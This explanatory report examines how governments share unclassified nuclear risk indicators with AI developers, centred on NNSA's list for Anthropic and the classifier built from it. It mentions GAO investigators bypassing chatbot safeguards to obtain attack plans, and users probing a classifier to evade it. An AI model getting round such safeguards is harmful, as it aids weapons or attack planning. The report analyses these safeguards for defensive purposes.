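# Sharing restricted but unclassified risk information with AI developers

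## Why governments share risk information below the classified level

Governments know a great deal about how people make weapons, steal dangerous materials and sabotage infrastructure, including the warning signs. A risk indicator is a topic, term or technical detail whose appearance suggests that someone may be working towards a weapon or an attack. An indicator list is a set of these that a government compiles and gives to a company. Such lists are useful to AI chatbot developers because their customers ask about physics, chemistry and computer security every day, and a few of those customers may mean harm. By August 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, had given a list of nuclear risk indicators to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The list was not available to the public, but Anthropic's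 ordinary staff could read it.

Governments share this information because they and AI developers each have knowledge the other lacks. Government weapons specialists can tell a reactor engineer's question from a bomb designer's, but they do not see what people type into a commercial chatbot. Developers see the conversations and build the safeguards, but they can't be sure which technical details should concern them. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the difficulty as distinguishing a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets.

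Secrecy keeps realistic information about threats and weak points from AI developers. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, held workshops with nuclear security experts. Its *Research Update* (2026) reports that without such information, developers struggle to work out how harm could occur, design tests for dangerous abilities, or decide how much ability is too much. The workshops avoided this problem by covering the security of civilian nuclear materials and facilities rather than weapon design, so experts could say more without touching classified matters.

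Officials also have new reasons not to leave the job to developers alone. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, obtained feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under twelve hours each, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November; their prompts triggered the safeguards of all four products, but the investigators then defeated those safeguards with common bypassing techniques. Google responded that GAO had tested older models, and Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). Indicator lists help developers recognise worrying requests, which is only part of stopping them. The test is a weaker argument for better lists than it looks, because the safeguards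 did react to the prompts and the investigators then easily got past them.

### Classified, public and controlled

In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the main rules for classified information. It was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, the federal office that oversees classification, published *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*. An authorized official may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if it falls into one of eight categories and the official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The categories include weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. Information is Confidential if its release could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top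 Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Only people with clearance may see classified information, and only in approved places. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 provides a separate legal basis for keeping nuclear information secret.

Controlled information is unclassified, but a law, regulation or agreement limits how people may handle and share it. In the United States, most of it falls under a federal programme called Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the programme's rules bind an outside company only through an agreement. Public information is information that anyone may read.

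If an agency gave a developer a classified indicator list, the list would stay fairly safe from adversaries but would be close to useless for building a product. Only cleared engineers could read it, on approved machines, while a safeguard has to run on the ordinary servers that handle the public's conversations. Under the executive order, anyone who extracts or summarises classified information must carry its markings over to the new document, so any test questions an engineer made from the list would also be classified.

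Publishing the list would give everyone access to it, including small developers and people who run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Outside scientists could point out its mistakes. But the people the list is meant to catch would also read it, and would learn which details the experts watch for and which words to avoid.

The controlled list is a compromise in which officials leave out whatever would require classification and give the rest to chosen companies on conditions. The executive order already requires something similar. Where practicable, officials must move a small classified portion into a separate addendum, or prepare a version that can circulate at the lowest possible classification level or in unclassified form. Anthropic likewise described the nuclear list as written at a level that let its own team use it. However, the omitted information may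 be exactly the detail needed to tell a dangerous question from an innocent one, and the rest is now held by a company whose product anyone can query.

### What agencies share and what developers do with it

Besides indicators, agencies share test questions, which show a developer what a worrying request looks like. NNSA, for example, supplied Anthropic with example prompts. Developers also need to know what attackers currently cannot do. Without that information, they can hardly set a capability threshold, the level of skill at which a model counts as dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Test results show a company where its product failed. GAO cut specific results and model information from its public report to prevent misuse, but gave its findings to the AI companies on request, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

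Vulnerability reports describe weaknesses in software or equipment that an attacker could exploit. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* summarizes an executive order of June 2, 2026 that provides for a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity and a framework to evaluate AI risks. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) also lists classified benchmarking of AI models as one of the order's provisions, so some of this material will stay classified.

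It is unclear, even to Congress, how much information is shared overall. In March 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was still asking GAO to find out how law enforcement and intelligence agencies work with technology companies to limit violent extremists' use of AI.

A developer that receives indicators can use them in four ways. The most visible is a content classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign. Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter. Engineers write or generate sample conversations, some containing the indicators and some containing only similar material, and label each one. They train or instruct a model to reproduce the labels, test it on new samples, and run it on real traffic. If it flags a conversation, the developer may block it or review it more closely.

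Before training a model, the developer can filter the training text, removing documents that match the indicators so that the model has less chance to learn the material. The Frontier Model Forum considers this promising but regards its effectiveness as an open research question. The developer can also use indicators to teach refusals, by training the model on examples in which it declines a dangerous request and answers a similar but harmless one. The harmless requests matter because, as Anthropic notes, an overcautious model might turn away a student with nuclear engineering coursework. Finally, the developer can use indicators to decide what to test. Its staff can ask a new model about the listed topics and see how much it reveals, or run a content classifier on hundreds of invented conversations and count its mistakes.

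All of this work creates derived material, meaning anything made from a controlled list, including test prompts, labels, training examples, instructions, and trained weights. The list's contents soon exist in many forms besides the original document.

Indicators work better for some dangers than for others. The experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum thought that the main obstacle for someone trying to steal nuclear material or build a bomb is obtaining the material, and that inherently harmful knowledge is harder to identify in the nuclear field than in biology or chemistry. They saw a case for putting most of the effort into the locks, guards and computer networks at nuclear facilities. If they are right, even an excellent list of nuclear indicators would address one of the less important parts of the risk.

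### Why a list of public facts can be sensitive

There are two reasons to restrict a list of indicators, even though many of the indicators are facts that anyone can find in a library.

Unclassified information can still be risky to release because selecting it shows an adversary what matters. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Some of these hazards come from specific data, such as a weapon blueprint. Others are attention hazards, in which drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk even if the idea is already "known". Bostrom explains that there are countless ways to do harm, so anyone who points out a few especially good ones has done much of an adversary's search for the one most likely to work. The better defenders concentrate on their worst weaknesses,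 therefore, the more useful their conclusions, including indicator lists, are to an attacker.

Secrecy can increase the risk from dangerous information, because an adversary who notices that officials are hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom recalls that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Announcing that a list exists similarly reveals that there is something worth extracting. Bostrom catalogued such hazards but did not try to measure how common or serious they are, so officials can use his catalogue as a reason for caution about a particular list, but not to decide how much caution it warrants.

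The other reason is that facts that reveal little individually may reveal something when combined. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not show and that meets the ordinary standards for classification. A federal appeals court expressed the same idea in 1978, when it compared intelligence gathering to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces.

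Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, argued under an earlier executive order against classifying compilations of unclassified information. Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, pointed out that an adversary who can get the individual items can compile them himself. He also reasoned that if releasing each item does no damage, releasing any number of them does none either. If the compilation does reveal a secret, he thought, someone made an error earlier, and the remedy is to classify one of the items.

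Adding up the damage from each fact assumes that damage is additive, which is the point in dispute. Two facts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Classifying the individual pieces fails for indicators in particular, because an agency can classify a piece it controls but not a page in a university textbook.

More usefully, Quist distinguished compilations that a clerk could prepare from those that need an expert. His examples of clerical work include a table of road distances between cities and a list of all the report titles that an agency issued in a year. These require no judgement, and he saw no reason to keep them secret. An expert who picks out the reliable or important items adds information, and officials should ask whether that addition needs protection. Quist applied this distinction to two court cases. In 1976 a court ordered the Defense Department to release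 unclassified titles of research reports, although the department feared that the full list would show trends in its research. In 1978 another court let the National Security Council withhold a list of its study memoranda, including unclassified titles, because the list also gave their dates and sequence, from which a foreign analyst could have worked out what worried the government and when.

An indicator list belongs with the expert compilations, so Quist's argument supports some restriction on such lists, although people might cite it against restricting them. Quist rejected the idea that the labour of gathering facts could by itself justify secrecy, and AI has since greatly reduced that labour. In the GAO test, chatbots combined existing information within hours, where a person might have needed weeks or months. A controlled list still protects the judgement about which facts matter.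 If that judgement reveals too much, officials may have to classify the list, so whoever writes a shareable list has to check what the entries reveal together as well as singly.

### Precision and exposure

An invented case shows how this affects the quality of a list. A bakers' guild sells a famous rye loaf and asks a chatbot company to notice customers who are trying to copy it. The secret is to mix rye malt with smoked pear juice. Both ingredients appear in ordinary cookbooks, but no cookbook combines them. Of 100,000 conversations about baking, 20 come from people trying to copy the loaf. The guild considers three possible indicators.

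| Indicator | Conversations flagged | Copyists among them | What a reader of the indicator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rye bread | 5,000 | 20 | Nothing new |
| Rye malt with fruit juice | 300 | 19 | That a few dozen fruits are worth trying |
| Rye malt with smoked pear juice | 24 | 18 | The secret |

The indicator "rye bread" catches every copyist, but only one flag in 250 is correct, so the company would either annoy thousands of home bakers or give up reading the flags. With "smoked pear juice", three flags in four are correct and one employee can check them all in a morning, though it misses two copyists who describe the ingredient in other words. The improvement comes entirely from the detail the guild wanted to hide, so if the indicator leaks, rivals get the recipe and learn which wording to avoid. "Fruit juice" produces more false alarms than "smoked pear juice" but far fewer than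 "rye bread", and if it leaks, it shortens a rival's search without ending it.

Real lists of indicators face the same pressure to be specific, especially where dangerous conversations are rare, because a vague indicator then produces so many false alarms that the few real cases are hard to find. Developers also have to decide how much detail to include in their own publications. Anthropic published its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) in redacted form, partly because the full version contained information that could help threat actors.

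Officials are willing to write a more precise list when they expect the company to protect it well. If the guild trusts both the company's staff and its chatbot, it can name pear juice. It should list only "fruit" if it suspects that a customer could work out the indicator by trying ingredients one at a time and seeing which conversations the company blocks.

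## The nuclear risk indicator list and the classifier built from it

NNSA's list for Anthropic is probably the best-documented case of a government giving risk indicators to an AI developer, although nearly all the public detail comes from Anthropic. The list's contents are private, but outsiders know the order of events, the rough design of the content classifier and a few test results, which is enough to judge how much can be concluded from those results.

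### Testing Claude in a Top Secret environment

The work began in April 2024 as a test of the model itself. NNSA's specialists started red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, posing as hostile users to find out whether it could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. The testing took place in a Top Secret environment, and Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed that no frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, had run in a Top Secret environment before. NNSA later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot that was due to end in February 2025.

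Both the questions and the answers in such a conversation can be secret. A weapons expert's questions show what the expert considers important, and the expert can only judge the answers by comparing them with classified knowledge. Questions typed into the public version of Claude would have ended up on ordinary company servers. Bringing the model into a secure environment let the experts ask what they liked.

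Anthropic also kept the pilot's findings from the public, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Claude gave the testers anything alarming or only textbook physics.

After about a year, the two sides also began working on detection. NNSA drew on its testers' experience to write the indicator list. Anthropic says the list is meant to separate worrying conversations about weapons development from benign ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

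### Why Restricted Data makes such a list hard to write

Classification under Executive Order 13526 depends on an official's decision. The Atomic Energy Act, which covers most nuclear weapons information, instead defines a category called Restricted Data by its subject: all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or using that material to generate energy. Such data is secret from the moment it exists until the Energy Department declassifies it, without any official decision and regardless of who produced it, which is why specialists call it "born secret". On its face, the definition covers even data created by a university physicist who has never seen a government document. How far the government could enforce this against a private person is disputed.

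The U.S. Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018), a public guide for officials who handle classified papers, describes the practical consequences. Documents containing Restricted Data are never declassified automatically on a set date or event, as other classified documents usually are, and only the department's own reviewers may declassify them. Outside the Defense Department, anyone who reads Restricted Data at the Secret level needs a "Q" clearance, which requires a background investigation. In 1954 Congress moved information that deals mainly with the military use of weapons into a separate category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name.

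The first difficulty in writing an indicator list is that the definition is broad. It covers reactors as well as bombs, so much ordinary reactor science is public only because officials released it. The list has to distinguish weapons work from energy and medicine, and the details that do this best are probably close to the limit of what officials have released. The drafters have to check each phrase against that limit and then, as with any compilation, check the phrases together.

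People writing about nuclear risks also have less discretion than people writing about other dangers. An official describing weak points in a power grid can judge that a detail would do little damage and leave it unclassified. But a detail that counts as Restricted Data stays secret until the Energy Department formally declassifies it, however harmless it looks. NNSA staff worked within that department, while another agency that wanted to write a nuclear list would have to ask the department to declassify the details it needed.

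Keeping the list unclassified probably limits the explanations more than the indicators, because the reason a detail matters is more likely to be secret than the detail itself. An engineer who knows the reason can recognise the same idea in different words, but one who has only the list has to guess at the variations.

The problem continues after the company receives the list. Anthropic had to invent realistic examples of worrying questions, and one of them might happen to contain a correct detail that is still secret. That detail would be Restricted Data under the Act, even if nobody who wrote the question had a clearance, and a government reviewer who singled it out might confirm that it was right. There is no public sign that this happened, but the possibility helps explain why Anthropic considered the gap between a national security agency and a private company a harder problem than anything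 technical.

### The key word list that anyone can read

The Energy Department published its 2018 guide, which also contains nuclear indicators. The guide is meant to help government staff notice when a classified document may contain Restricted Data, so that they send it to the department for expert review. The department warns that the guide will not help readers determine what is classified. Much of its use is in archives. Congress requires agencies to review historical records page by page before releasing them, unless a series of files is highly unlikely to contain nuclear secrets.

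After an overview of sensitive subjects, the guide gives three alphabetical lists: technical words and phrases, sites and organisations, and the names of people who often appear in the nuclear programme's papers. Each technical term is listed with the subject in which it is sensitive. Some terms always require referral, while others depend on context. The department's example is an ordinary English word that is sensitive in one kind of technical passage but not in a passage about physical security. A reviewer who is unsure of the context should refer the document.

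That rule is sensible for an archive because the people who wrote the documents weren't choosing their words to get past the reviewer, somebody reads the pages anyway, and an unnecessary referral only takes up some of an expert's time. It would work badly on a chatbot. A student writing about the Manhattan Project would match many entries, and a malicious user could read the guide and pick other words. In the bakers' guild example, the public list would be close to "rye bread", since it catches a lot and reveals little beyond the subjects the Act already names.

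The 2018 guide leaves some decisions to the department's reviewers, but no expert was going to read each conversation checked against NNSA's list for Anthropic. The list's entries, whatever they are, therefore need to contain more of the experts' judgement about what separates a dangerous discussion from an innocent one.

### From the list to a working content classifier

Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a content classifier that labels conversations in real time. They could not check it by running it on real conversations and asking NNSA's experts which ones were dangerous, because Anthropic had to protect its users' data and NNSA had to keep part of its knowledge classified.

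They used invented, or synthetic, prompts instead. NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the content classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched each prompt's correct label. Anthropic then made adjustments and repeated the cycle.

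This is a neat solution, since NNSA never has to see a customer's conversation or explain its reasoning. But NNSA chose the indicators on the list, supplied the examples and checked the labels, so the test measures how well the content classifier reproduces NNSA's opinion. If NNSA's experts had overlooked some route to a weapon, the synthetic prompts would probably have missed it too, and the score would have been just as high.

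Anthropic was already running the content classifier on real traffic when it announced the project on August 21, 2025. It called this an experimental addition to its safeguards and said that the classifier covered a percentage of Claude's traffic, but didn't give the percentage. Without that figure, the detection rate doesn't show what share of all concerning conversations the classifier catches. If it detects 95% of the concerning conversations it checks but checks only a tenth of all conversations, it catches fewer than one in ten concerning conversations overall.

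### What the test results support

Anthropic reported that, in what it called preliminary testing, the content classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The classifier labelled the other 5.2% of concerning prompts benign. Axios first described that 5.2% as benign conversations labelled harmful, then corrected its story.

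The error rates imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. There were no false alarms, so every error was a concerning prompt that the content classifier missed. These misses were 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. If all the figures describe one set of more than 300 prompts, the smallest number of misses that fits them is 12, in a set of 312 to 320 prompts, of which about 80 to 90 were benign.

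Eighty benign prompts is a small sample from which to conclude that false alarms are rare. If the content classifier really flagged 3.7% of benign prompts of this kind, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.963^80) of getting all 80 right. By the usual statistical convention, then, the test rules out false-positive rates above about 3.7%, but not lower ones. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The result is also compatible with the system flagging one such discussion in thirty.

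The detection rate is more reliable because the number of concerning prompts was larger. With 12 misses in about 230 prompts, the true miss rate for similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%.

Both estimates assume that the test prompts were new to the content classifier. Anthropic refined the classifier over several rounds of feedback, and Axios reported that the company used synthetic prompts for both training and testing. If some of the final test prompts had also guided those refinements, the results would overstate how well the classifier performs on new prompts. The estimates also assume that real conversations resemble the synthetic ones, but Anthropic found the real traffic "more complex and surprising".

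Axios and FedScoop both quoted the 96% accuracy figure, which is the least useful of the three. Accuracy depends on the mix of concerning and benign cases, and nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. If only one real conversation in 100,000 is concerning, a program that labelled every conversation benign would be 99.999% accurate but miss every concerning one.

### When dangerous conversations are rare

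The figure that matters most to the people reading the flags is the share of flags that are right, and it depends heavily on how rare the dangerous conversations are. Anthropic has said only that nuclear conversations are rare, so any number here is an assumption. Take one concerning conversation in 100,000, the 94.8% detection rate from the test, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, far lower than 80 prompts could establish. The share of correct flags is then

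0.948 × 0.00001 ÷ (0.948 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0094,

which is under 1%. In 10 million conversations there would be 100 concerning ones, and the content classifier would flag about 95 of them along with 10,000 innocent ones. The table repeats the calculation for other false-positive rates. Its last column gives the number of benign prompts that a developer would have to test, without a single error, to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher.

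| False-positive rate | False flags in 10 million conversations | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right | Error-free benign prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 370,000 | 95 | 0.03% | 80 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 49% | 300,000 |

This is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear technology and the classifier is unlikely to flag them. The benign test prompts presumably covered the awkward cases, such as reactors and medical isotopes. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 touches on nuclear matters and that the classifier never flags any of the others. A false-positive rate of 3.7% on the nuclear conversations would then produce 370 false flags in 10 million conversations. About one flag in five would be right, and a small team could handle the workload.

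If nuclear weapons came into the news and ten times as many people asked about them, the share of flags that are right would fall from one in five to one in forty. False flags would rise to 3,700, while the number of people seeking a weapon would stay about the same.

Events in the Middle East in 2025 drew attention to nuclear weapons, and the content classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step, hierarchical summarisation, in which an automated system reviews several flagged conversations together. The added context showed that they were harmless discussions of current events. Many similar questions about a country's nuclear programme in the week of a crisis suggest that people are following the news, which can be hard to tell from a single question.

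A second step can greatly reduce the share of flags that are false. If it cleared 99% of the 10,000 false flags in the earlier example and mistakenly cleared 5% of the correct ones, reviewers would be left with 100 false flags and 90 correct ones. These rates are invented, and Anthropic's account does not include real ones. Of the two rates, the rate of mistaken clearances matters more, because a person seeking a weapon could also ask about it during a crisis, and a summary of many similar conversations might hide what is odd about one of them.

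Anthropic cites an unplanned test as evidence that the content classifier catches what it should. Some of its own red teamers were testing Claude with deliberately worrying prompts, unaware that the new classifier was running, and it flagged their prompts. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, since nobody had written the prompts to test the classifier. But the red teamers worked for Anthropic, the company did not say how many of their prompts got through, and they had no particular reason to disguise a nuclear question from a system they did not know about. People who know about the classifier and rephrase their questions until they are no longer flagged are a harder test. They may also learn something about the indicator list from which questions are flagged.

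### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She regards the effort as a magic trick and security theatre. Her criticism appeared in a WIRED article on Anthropic's plan, which the institute summarises on its site. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it cannot reveal them and the content classifier serves no purpose.

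The argument also casts doubt on the year of testing. If NNSA's experts asked Claude many questions and got no secrets out of it, they might have asked everything worth asking and found the model safe, or they might have asked poor questions of a model that had no secrets to reveal. Since the result would be the same either way, a clean record from a model without secret training data cannot show that the testing was thorough, and it is weak support for a list that draws on that testing.

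The best reply is that Claude could produce dangerous output without having read a secret, by putting public facts together. When the pilot became public, Wendin Smith, then the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the reason for testing was AI's ability to "generate outputs" that could represent nuclear or radiological risks. Experts at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops similarly worried that a model might draw new inferences about a civilian facility's layout or supply chain from scattered public data, and so reduce the expertise an attacker needs. The Atomic Energy Act rests on a similar assumption, since it makes information secret regardless of who produced it, which would have little point if nobody outside the government could work it out.

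A content classifier also examines what the user asks. Someone who persistently questions Claude about weapon design may deserve attention even if every answer is useless, just as a bank would want to know about a customer who keeps asking how the vault alarm works. The indicators come from weapons specialists, so their value does not depend entirely on how much Claude revealed.

So Khlaaf's conclusion that the content classifier is moot seems too strong. Her doubts about how thorough the testing was are harder to answer, because NNSA and Anthropic have not published what the testers asked or found, and the later test of the content classifier could not have exposed a gap in the list. The two models that Axios named, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. It would be unwise to apply whatever NNSA concluded about them to the far more capable models of late 2026, which are better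 at the kind of synthesis that the reply to Khlaaf depends on.

### What reached other developers

Anthropic wanted the project to be a model for the industry. In August 2025 it promised to share its "approach" with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. It is unclear whether "approach" meant a description of the method, the content classifier, or the indicator list. Anthropic wrote of a blueprint that developers could use "in partnership with NNSA", which suggests that each company would go to the government for its own list. The government may also have limited Anthropic's right to share its copy, depending on the list's legal status.

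Five months later, there was little sign that other developers had received a list. The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 update mentions content classifiers that flag key words as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's announcement. It reports no shared nuclear list and no other developer using one, and it lists better information-sharing between the AI and nuclear communities as future work. The forum's workshops had also avoided weapon design, which was a reasonable choice for an industry body but left out the subject of NNSA's list.

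No other developer appears to have announced that it has adopted the list or built its own content classifier from it, though one may have done so quietly. If none has, a person whom Claude flags can ask a competing chatbot the same question, and NNSA's work protects only one company's products.

### The partnership after February 2026

The partnership then ran into a political dispute unrelated to the list. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months to phase it out at agencies such as the Defense Department (Fortune, 2026). The defense secretary designated the company a supply-chain risk. A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with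 Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

On March 9 Anthropic sued in a federal court in California to challenge both the president's order and the designation. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic names the Energy Department and its secretary among the defendants and argues that the government was retaliating against it for speech protected by the First Amendment. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, a label that usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

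As of early December 2026, neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced whether their nuclear work has resumed or ended. The president's order concerned the government's use of Anthropic's technology, which plainly includes red teaming Claude on a government system. It might not include sending Anthropic a revised list or checking its labels, but officials could easily decide to avoid both after so public a dispute. Meanwhile, NNSA has continued to build secure computing with Amazon Web Services, including a cloud environment for Secret and Restricted Data announced in June 2026 (NNSA, 2026). NNSA's experts might eventually be able to test other companies' models there.

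Anthropic can keep running the content classifier without the government's help, but updating it would be harder. Anthropic would need NNSA's specialists to add indicators as models and users change, and to check whether the new labels are right. Anthropic presumably still has the list. Neither side has said publicly whether NNSA asked for it back, and returning the list would not remove what Anthropic had already built from it.

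## The legal categories for controlled information

The legal category of NNSA's nuclear list determines whether Anthropic may keep it, show it to a competitor or let a foreign engineer work on it. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has named the category, and no public document appears to name it. Several categories would fit a restricted list that a company's ordinary staff can read, and they impose very different duties.

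### One programme in place of a hundred labels

Until 2010, each US agency decided for itself how to protect information that was sensitive but not classified. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) put the number of different markings at more than 100. *A New Policy on Controlled Unclassified Info* (Aftergood, 2010) mentions the markings "sensitive but unclassified" and "for official use only". According to the Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*, agencies had created some categories because a statute required them and others because they saw a need, and many categories had no clear public definition. In *Executive Order 13556* (2010), the Obama administration called the result an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" that protected documents unevenly and hindered legitimate sharing.

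The order set up the CUI programme. An agency may now restrict unclassified information only where a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or specifically permits it. Under the programme's detailed rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), an agency's general powers and its own risk assessments are not sufficient grounds. NARA's public registry lists the approved categories, with the legal authority for each, the marking used on documents and the procedure for ending control.

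This is convenient for a company that deals with several agencies, but awkward for officials who want to share warnings about a new danger. To restrict a list, they need a category that covers it, or a legal authority on which NARA could base a new one. Their belief that the list would help an attacker is not enough. Nuclear security has many such authorities because Congress has legislated about it since the 1940s. For a danger that Congress has never addressed, the agency might have to choose between classifying the list and leaving it unprotected.

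Whether information is CUI also depends on its origin. The category covers information that the government creates or possesses, or that others create or possess on its behalf. If a developer's own scientists compiled an identical list from textbooks, the CUI rules would not apply to their copy, although the Atomic Energy Act might if the subject was nuclear weapons.

Information is CUI Basic when a law permits agencies to protect it but contains no handling instructions. One uniform set of rules applies to all CUI Basic. When the law contains handling instructions, the information is CUI Specified. Those instructions take priority, and the Basic rules cover anything they omit. The instructions may be stricter than the Basic rules or merely different, so CUI Specified is not a higher grade than CUI Basic.

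### Access and agreements under CUI Basic

Agencies should share CUI Basic when doing so furthers a "lawful Government purpose". The term covers any activity that the US government authorises or recognises as within its own legal powers or those of outside bodies such as state police. Detecting people who want to build a nuclear weapon surely qualifies, whichever developer NNSA chooses to help. If NNSA's list is CUI Basic, this test does not explain why only one company is known to have received it.

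The test concerns the purpose of sharing and does not require a background check or particular citizenship. The official who shares the material must reasonably expect that the recipients are authorised to receive it and have a basic understanding of how to handle it.

An agency that wants to limit who can see the information can add a limited dissemination marking, but the marking must come from NARA's registry. DL ONLY, for instance, restricts a document to the people or organisations on an attached list, and would suit an indicator list. NOFORN excludes everyone who is not a US citizen, which would be a problem for an AI developer because many of the engineers who build its safeguards may be foreign nationals. Only the agency that designated the information may add these markings. If officials have checked their agency's policy and still have significant doubt about whether a marking is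 appropriate, they should leave it off.

Before sharing controlled unclassified information (CUI) outside the government, an agency should sign a formal agreement with the recipient "whenever feasible". The agreement must at least require the recipient to follow the CUI rules, accept that misuse is subject to any penalties the relevant laws provide, and report any failure to comply. If an agreement is not feasible but the agency's mission requires it to share the information, it may do so, but it must tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" protecting it. The CUI programme cannot compel the recipient to follow that advice.

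The Code of Federal Regulations also forbids agencies to add handling restrictions to these agreements beyond those the programme permits. This stops agencies from recreating their separate rules one contract at a time. It also seems to prevent an agency from adding its own clause for AI developers, such as a ban on training a publicly available model on the list. An agency that wanted such a clause would need support for it in the registry or in the law behind the category, and without that support could only decline to share.

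### Nuclear weapons, reactors and airports

Three older categories cover information that is more like an indicator list than most CUI is. Each has its own statute and handling rules, so all three count as CUI Specified under the programme's definitions.

Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) is the category closest in subject to NNSA's list. Its legal basis is section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act, and the Energy Department, which includes NNSA, applies it under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2022). UCNI covers the design of certain nuclear facilities, mostly government ones, and the security measures that protect them and their materials. It also covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons if the information was once Restricted Data. Basic science is exempt, and in every case officials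 must find that release could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by significantly increasing the likelihood that someone illegally builds a nuclear weapon, or steals or sabotages nuclear material or facilities.

Only some entries on an indicator list would meet these conditions. A declassified detail of weapon design could be UCNI because it was once secret. A suspicious combination of questions that was never classified could qualify only if it concerned the design or security of a facility. One qualifying entry is enough for officials to mark the whole document. But if an engineer copied only entries that don't qualify into a set of test prompts, the prompts would contain no UCNI.

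Under the UCNI rules, officials cannot control a document that is already widely available in libraries or through an ordinary internet search, but they can control the same information in another document that is not. They could therefore control an unpublished list even if the facts on it are public. In the bakers' guild example, the cookbook that mentions smoked pear juice remains available, but the guild can still restrict access to its own note about the juice.

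To have routine access to UCNI, a person must need to know the information for official duties or other government-authorised work. They must also belong to an eligible group, such as the members of any organisation that has a formal agreement with the government. They need not be US citizens, though the energy secretary may set extra conditions for foreigners. Anyone with routine access can extend it to another eligible person. An engineer at one developer could therefore pass a UCNI list to a colleague without asking NNSA, and apparently even to someone at a competitor, if the competitor had its own agreement and that person needed the list for government-authorised work.

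Safeguards Information covers security at civilian nuclear sites, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* lists security plans, alarm layouts, the arrival times of response forces and uncorrected weaknesses. It also lists a document describing the attackers that a site must be ready to face. Like an indicator list, that document records what experts expect an attacker to know and do.

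The NRC's access rules are the strictest of the three. A reader must have an established need to know, undergo an FBI criminal records check, and have a background check or other approved evidence that they are trustworthy and reliable. Staff may process the information only on a computer that is not connected to any network open to unauthorised users, unless the NRC approves another system. These rules are workable for a security plan that a few dozen people consult, but without special permission a developer could hardly build a list in this category into a content classifier, which has to run on connected servers. The rules may loosen. In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing several prescriptive security requirements with performance-based ones, including for organisations that handle Safeguards Information, and ANS's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* lists information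 handling among the areas affected.

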